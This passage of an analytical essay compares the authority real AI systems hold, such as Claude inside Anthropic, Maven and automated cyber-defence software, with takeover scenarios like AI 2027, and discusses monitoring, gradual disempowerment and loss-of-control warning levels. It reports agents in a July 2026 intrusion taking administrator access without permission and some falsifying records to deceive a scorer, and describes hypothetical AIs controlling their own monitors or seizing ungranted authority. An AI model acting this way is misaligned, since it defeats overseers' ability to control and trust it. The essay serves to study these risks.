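The word "informing" matters because a president could follow every rule and still act on a false warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more. This reason for doubt came from outside the warning system. An officer whose radar summary, intelligence briefing and list of options all came from one AI system would find it much harder to come up with an independent reason to doubt it.

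### Cyber defence without waiting for approval

The weapons directive doesn't cover cyber systems. Companies that sell cyber-defence software have gone further than armies in letting software act alone, because an intruder may spread ransomware while the person who could stop it is asleep.

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from devices, email and user accounts. When it detects an attack with enough confidence, it can disable an account, or contain a device by having the customer's other protected devices block communication with it. It does this without prior approval, but staff can see what it did afterwards and undo it. Darktrace, a British security company, sells software that learns how each device normally behaves and blocks unusual connections. Customers can let it act by itself or require confirmation first, and some might require confirmation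 during office hours but not at night.

This is formal operational authority across a fleet, and in that respect it exceeds what public evidence shows Maven has. But the software selects from a short list of responses, most of them easy to reverse. For example, it can lock a suspected intruder out of a laptop, but it cannot decide that the company needs a new administrator.

False alarms are a good reason to keep the list short. Suppose a company's software assesses each of its 50,000 devices once a day. If one assessment in 100,000 wrongly isolates a device, the company loses the use of a working computer about every two days. At one in 1,000, the software cuts off 50 a day, and the company will probably turn it off. An error can also affect many computers at once. In April 2010, an update from the antivirus company McAfee mistook an essential part of Windows XP for a virus. Customers had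 authorised the software to quarantine viruses, so it quarantined that part of Windows, and computers around the world crashed or lost their network connections.

An attacker who doesn't hold this authority could still exploit it by making a security engineer's account look compromised. The defence software might then lock out the one person who would have noticed the real attack. Companies can exempt some accounts and devices, including emergency accounts, from automatic action, but an intruder who captures an exempt account can then use it without triggering that action.

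Newer agents built on language models often have less authority than this older software. Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent looks for gaps in the rules about who can sign in and from where. It can create a new rule, but the rule only records what it would have blocked until an administrator turns it on. During the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's language-model monitor could raise the alarm, but people had to respond. With permission to isolate machines, the monitor might have ended the attack much sooner, but a mistake by the monitor or a successful attempt to deceive it would also have been far more damaging.

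### How close the scores are

For comparison, the last row gives Agent-4's scores for September 2027.

| System | Reach | Depth | Duration | Revocability | Power over oversight | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude inside Anthropic | Much of the company's research and engineering | Change, within screened limits | Standing | High | Some, through safety research; access to monitoring tools unclear | One sector |
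| Maven in the Iran war | Target planning across one war | Propose | Standing | High, though planning would slow down | Slight, through what commanders see | One sector |
| Automated cyber defence | A customer's whole protected fleet | Change, from a short list | Standing | High | Serious if it can disable security staff | One sector for each customer, many for the supplier |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | Much of one company | Change, and probably administer for security | Standing | High, by committee vote | Some, through its security role | One sector |

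Claude's row is uncomfortably similar to Agent-4's. The clearest difference is in depth, because Agent-4 probably administers the systems that protect OpenBrain from intruders and from Agent-4 itself. A company could close most of that gap with a single decision to assign Claude similar work, and outsiders might not hear about it for months. Claude is also less capable than Agent-4, but that wouldn't stop a company from making the change.

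Maven also has less depth of authority than the AIs in the later scenarios, which control weapons directly, though the difference shrinks if officers rarely reject its recommendations. Cyber defence software likewise has less depth of authority than the scenarios assume, because it can block people's access but can't decide who is given it.

The one-sector scores for Claude and Maven depend on each setting having its own AI. If Claude was running inside Maven in February, the same family of models was helping to plan a war and to build its own successors.

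## When, if ever, could projected and assumed authority converge?

Projected and assumed authority converge on a given measure when institutions plan to give a real AI system as much authority as an AI holds in a takeover scenario. Whether they are close to converging depends on the stage of the scenario. Claude's authority at Anthropic is already close to Agent-4's in September 2027 on most of the six measures. No published plan would give an AI nearly as much authority as Agent-5 has in mid-2028, when it controls all of OpenBrain's computing power and all the monitoring of itself, and nobody can realistically switch it off.

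The mid-2028 position is the more useful benchmark, because by then people in *AI 2027* have lost their last plausible chance of staying in control. A real AI in that position wouldn't necessarily have taken over, and it might behave well, but people would be relying on it to do so.

Convergence can be formal or effective. In formal convergence, humans have granted AI systems the powers that takeover scenarios assume, and an auditor could find the grant in a setting, a contract or a law. In effective convergence, humans still hold those powers but no longer use them.

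| Measure | Formal convergence | Effective convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One grant lets an AI change the fleets of many organisations | Many organisations make grants to copies of one model and never review them |
| Depth | Agents may hold roles that appoint administrators | People approve every role change an agent proposes |
| Duration | Grants have no end date | Staff renew expiring grants without looking at them |
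| Revocability | A rule or contract stops people switching the AI off | Switching it off would cost more than anyone will pay |
| Power over oversight | The AI runs the monitors, logs and alarms | The monitors work, but nobody acts on what they report |
| Spread | A government authorises one AI across many sectors | Companies in many sectors separately come to depend on the same model |

Formal convergence requires someone to decide to grant the AI authority on every measure. Refusing one, such as administrator roles, would leave the AI well short of Agent-5. Effective convergence can happen without any such decision, as people save themselves a little effort thousands of times, so it may be hard to date even afterwards.

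### Why organisations might grant more

Competition drives the plot of *AI 2027*, and real executives sometimes reason similarly. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cites a February interview in which Dario Amodei argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. By that reasoning, when democracies deploy such weapons depends on what their rivals do as well as on whether the weapons are safe.

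Attacks that move faster than people can respond are another reason. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. If an attack takes minutes and the engineer on call takes half an hour to wake up and log in, software has to act first, though it doesn't need much depth of authority to do so. The Centre also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper, not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Its statement therefore supports basic precautions at least as strongly as it supports autonomous defence.

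Human approval also becomes relatively more expensive as AI gets cheaper. Suppose an agent's action costs 10p and a one-minute check by somebody paid £30 an hour costs 50p. The check is then 83% of the total cost. If the action's price falls to 1p, the check is 98% of the total, and a manager who needs to save money will have almost nothing else to cut.

A good safety record makes that cut easier to defend. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 changes in a year without a serious accident. At 95% confidence, this rules out only accident rates above about

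3 ÷ 100,000,

so even a system that averages nearly three serious accidents a year could have a clean one. The record would reveal still less about an AI like Alex in Cotra's story, which behaves well because it can't yet gain from behaving badly.

### What holds authority back

Liability gives companies a reason to limit what their agents can do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800, but an electricity company that lost the same argument after a blackout could owe far more. A new European Union directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so its makers can be liable for some kinds of harm without proof of negligence.

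Certification can give AI systems authority directly, but it is slow. Europe's aviation regulator, for example, doesn't expect automation without human oversight until around 2050. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems, including some that help run water and electricity supplies. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying those requirements.

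The practical work of adopting AI adds to the delay. In the slowest scenario in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, companies take years to fit AI into complicated processes because they have to customise it, review its security and train their staff.

Public opinion is harder to weigh. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Their opposition may have more to do with electricity bills than with who administers the servers. But politicians have begun to object to AI authority itself. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

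Most of these forces act on formal authority. A regulator can require a human approver, but will find it much harder to make that person think carefully about what they approve. Liability could even make the problem worse if a company keeps a reviewer mainly to have somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

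### AI task length and the speed of approval

METR measures AI progress partly by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. In a year, that comes to

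2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10 times.

Authority over important systems usually changes through procurement and regulation, which take much longer than the 3.6 months in which AI time horizons double. If a company needs 18 months to choose, test and approve an agent, time horizons will double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. That would take the best public models from about 27 hours now to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A regulation that takes three years to write would be finished after ten doublings, an increase of about 1,000-fold.

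Two findings give good reason not to take those extrapolations literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

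Work inside companies also seems to be harder for AI than the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on benchmark scores with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in their own research. The estimated length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate was 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what Google saw. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, a factor of 33 would put it about five doublings, or 18 months, behind. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

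The contrast in speed is real, but a tenfold annual increase in task length doesn't mean a tenfold increase in useful work, let alone in authority. Authority can also stay the same for years and then change suddenly, as it did when Microsoft gave the AI Administrator role new powers in March.

A mismatch can also develop without any change in authority. A company that approved an agent 18 months ago may since have let the supplier replace the underlying model several times. The agent's account, role and all six scores are unchanged, but its model is now far more capable. The company tested the old model before approving the agent's permissions, and that approval now in effect covers models that didn't exist at the time.

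### How soon could AI be capable enough?

The *AI 2027* team expects the necessary capability very soon. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason is METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The most aggressive model the team used in August, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

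Until recently, progress had been slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to 75%. The November forecast therefore depends heavily on a few months of evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from METR's published account.

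Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who used to be more cautious, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where models have advanced fastest. Persistence and combining ideas from distant fields help in both, and AI researchers can run experiments to see whether an idea works. Patel acknowledges the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or found new fields, but replies that models have solved famous problems without doing so, and that AI companies care less about new theory than mathematicians do.

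In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil accepts that AIs can improve AI research, but doubts that this alone, with a fixed supply of computing power, would keep accelerating progress for long enough to matter. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

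Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then speed up all the way to superintelligence. Shortages of computing power for experiments could still get in the way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who described correlated failures in 2019, now thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

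Davidson's distinction affects how much authority an AI could hold. A company could put an AI in charge of its research and security once AI can do the work, even if AI progress never accelerates. An AI would probably also need accelerating progress to get around every limit humans set.

None of these forecasts gives a date by which AI systems will hold authority, and AI's use can diverge widely from its ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Patel calls it a mistake to conclude that GPT-6 could take over all white-collar work, because models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job. If Patel is right, AI may be running research at a few AI companies well before it runs much at a bank or a water company.

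### Does authority follow capability?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that as AI systems become more capable, they will gain authority slowly, if at all. They expect AI to transform society over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate steps, and the last is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. In dangerous settings, safety requirements slow adoption further.

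Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think people can limit an AI's power with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. Companies have commercial reasons to limit that power, because an agent that makes expensive mistakes is a bad product. On this view, projected authority stays limited for a long time, and it differs from the authority assumed in takeover scenarios mostly because those scenarios are wrong about how institutions behave.

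This argument seems strong for aircraft and power stations but much weaker for AI companies, which build the tools themselves, have staff who are keen to use them and need no regulator's permission to hand tasks to them. It also applies only to authority that people grant, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face got administrator access that nobody had granted them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes almost the opposite argument, without assuming a sudden jump in capability or an AI that schemes. The paper points out that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work and fights the wars, and its owners pay the taxes, those institutions can neglect people without weakening themselves.

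People might try to correct this by voting or spending differently, but their spending counts for less as their share of income falls, and a government that depends on AI companies for revenue has less reason to listen to voters. Losing influence in one system also weakens people's influence in the others. Kulveit and his co-authors think this loss could become irreversible and might even end in extinction.

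On the six measures, this would effectively be convergence, because reach and spread would be enormous and revocability very low. Depth would hardly matter. This could happen even if every AI had a modest job with no administrator rights and a human had signed every grant of authority.

So far the evidence mostly favours the slower view. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, uses "silent consensus" for the belief that AI will inevitably replace people in running society. He told an audience at Harvard that if people who hold this belief had heard about today's AI five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment by now. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also reports that he conceded this could change if companies run by AI begin to beat companies run by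 people. Such companies would put the pressure on their competitors that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

MIRI thinks the authority people grant AI could become irrelevant, because a superintelligence would soon build its own infrastructure. As a lower bound on how fast it could build, MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* describes algae, which are in effect solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. If MIRI is right, projected authority could stay low right up to a takeover, and there would never be a convergence that an auditor could measure. Defenders would have to keep the AI from becoming that capable, or make sure it didn't want to take over.

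### The dispute over a handover

In November 2026 AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever want convergence. Citing anonymous sources, Mills reported in Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees share the view that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Two weeks earlier, in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) had described a conversation with somebody at a large AI lab who didn't want rule by a benevolent AI but saw extinction as the only alternative.

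Mills compared this with Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give orders to their human members. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. An old product slide that came out in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

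Leaders at rival companies opposed the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Ball told Axios that the expectation of a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

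Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying, "We should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ..." He opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control while building similar products. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

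Castro suggests that the executives may disagree less than their language implies, which seems right. Amodei's distinction is also useful, and is close to the difference between doing most of an organisation's work and controlling its systems. It works well for a car but less well for an AI that decides which patients get intensive care or which districts lose power in a shortage, because completing those tasks means governing people to some extent.

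Both sides said very little about permissions. An executive could sincerely oppose a handover and still let an AI administer the company's clusters. Amodei offered the most concrete limit, saying that it may make sense to slow or stop some deployments, including those that let AI develop more powerful systems too autonomously. That limit bears directly on the authority Agent-4 uses to build Agent-5.

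In the blog post *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any company has worked out an alternative to handing control to AI. He argues that every proposal for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last, and that the only good option is not to build such AI. If he is right, companies could keep refusing to formally give AI systems the authority that takeover scenarios assume, yet gradually let them gain it in practice.

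### Roadmaps, emergencies and break-ins

If authority grows only as the roadmaps describe, no AI will formally hold as much authority as Agent-5 by 2030, because the plans don't clearly grant any AI administrator rights or power over oversight. An AI could more plausibly reach that level in practice, since operators may lose the staff who could manage without it, and narrow permissions granted to copies of one model can add up. These projections don't cover AI companies, which don't publish roadmaps for their own internal permissions.

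An emergency could widen AI systems' authority much faster. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects much of AI governance to be "built in a state of crisis". Ball mentions a wave of serious software flaws that AI systems found in core internet infrastructure in October, and expects other urgent problems to follow and overlap. A government facing fast attacks on hospitals and power companies might within days let an AI patch or disconnect machines across several sectors.

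A crisis might equally lead governments to give new powers to people instead of AI systems. In one ending of a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model, and hackers use the uncensored versions to overwhelm smaller companies and local governments. The EU responds by turning its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers to intervene. AI companies sell defensive models, but nobody puts a model in command. Even so, the agency would probably need AI to use its powers quickly enough, and its officers might end up approving whatever the AI recommended.

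Emergency grants of authority also tend to last. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 new surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A short emergency could therefore leave an AI with a standing grant, with high reach and spread, years before any roadmap would have allowed it. Depth would depend especially on whether the AI could change its own permissions and whether the grant ended unless renewed.

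Finally, a capable enough AI could take authority that nobody granted it. The date of convergence would then depend on how fast AI improves compared with the defences around it, and forecasts of deployment would not help much in predicting it. The danger would begin in 2027 or 2028 on Lifland and colleagues' timeline, and most likely much later on Erdil's. Models' success on undefended practice networks suggests that they can already extend a small foothold, but they would still have to keep it after somebody noticed. Narrow permissions would still help against any AI less capable than the one MIRI imagines.

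### Signs to watch for

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tracks seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. Level 0 means that nobody has observed any of these. Above it are five warning levels:

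- Level 1: the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: there are isolated incidents in real use, or several studies find the same behaviour.
- Level 3: incidents show a consistent pattern across deployments, or one system shows two or more of the behaviours.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread and cause measurable harm, three or more behaviours appear in a single case, or systems strategically conceal what they are doing.
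- Level 5: controls have failed, corrections don't work, and people are suffering harm on a large scale.

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors take no position on the current level, and the July intrusion shows why it is hard to assign one. The intrusion began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it reached another company's production systems. The agents acquired resources without permission and some falsified records to deceive the scorer, which meets one of the criteria for Level 3. The concealment suggests Level 4, although such incidents were not widespread. Level 3 is probably the best fit.

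The levels also have a blind spot, because they measure how AI systems behave and not how much authority they hold. An AI could administer every computer in a country, behave impeccably and stay at Level 0. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale, so it would help to watch authority separately. Several signs would be fairly easy to observe:

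- Microsoft or another large supplier lets agents hold roles that appoint administrators.
- AI companies put a model in charge of the systems that monitor it or its successors.
- Regulators in different sectors approve systems built on the same model.
- Organisations stop rehearsing how to work without their AI.
- Governments give AI systems emergency powers with no expiry date.

Effective authority needs a different kind of check. Officers or engineers may accept 99.9% of an AI's recommendations because it is right nearly all the time, or because they have stopped checking. Their employer can find out which by slipping in recommendations that are known to be wrong. Reviewers who reject 90 out of 100 of these still have a real say in the decision, while reviewers who reject only three have effectively left it to the AI.
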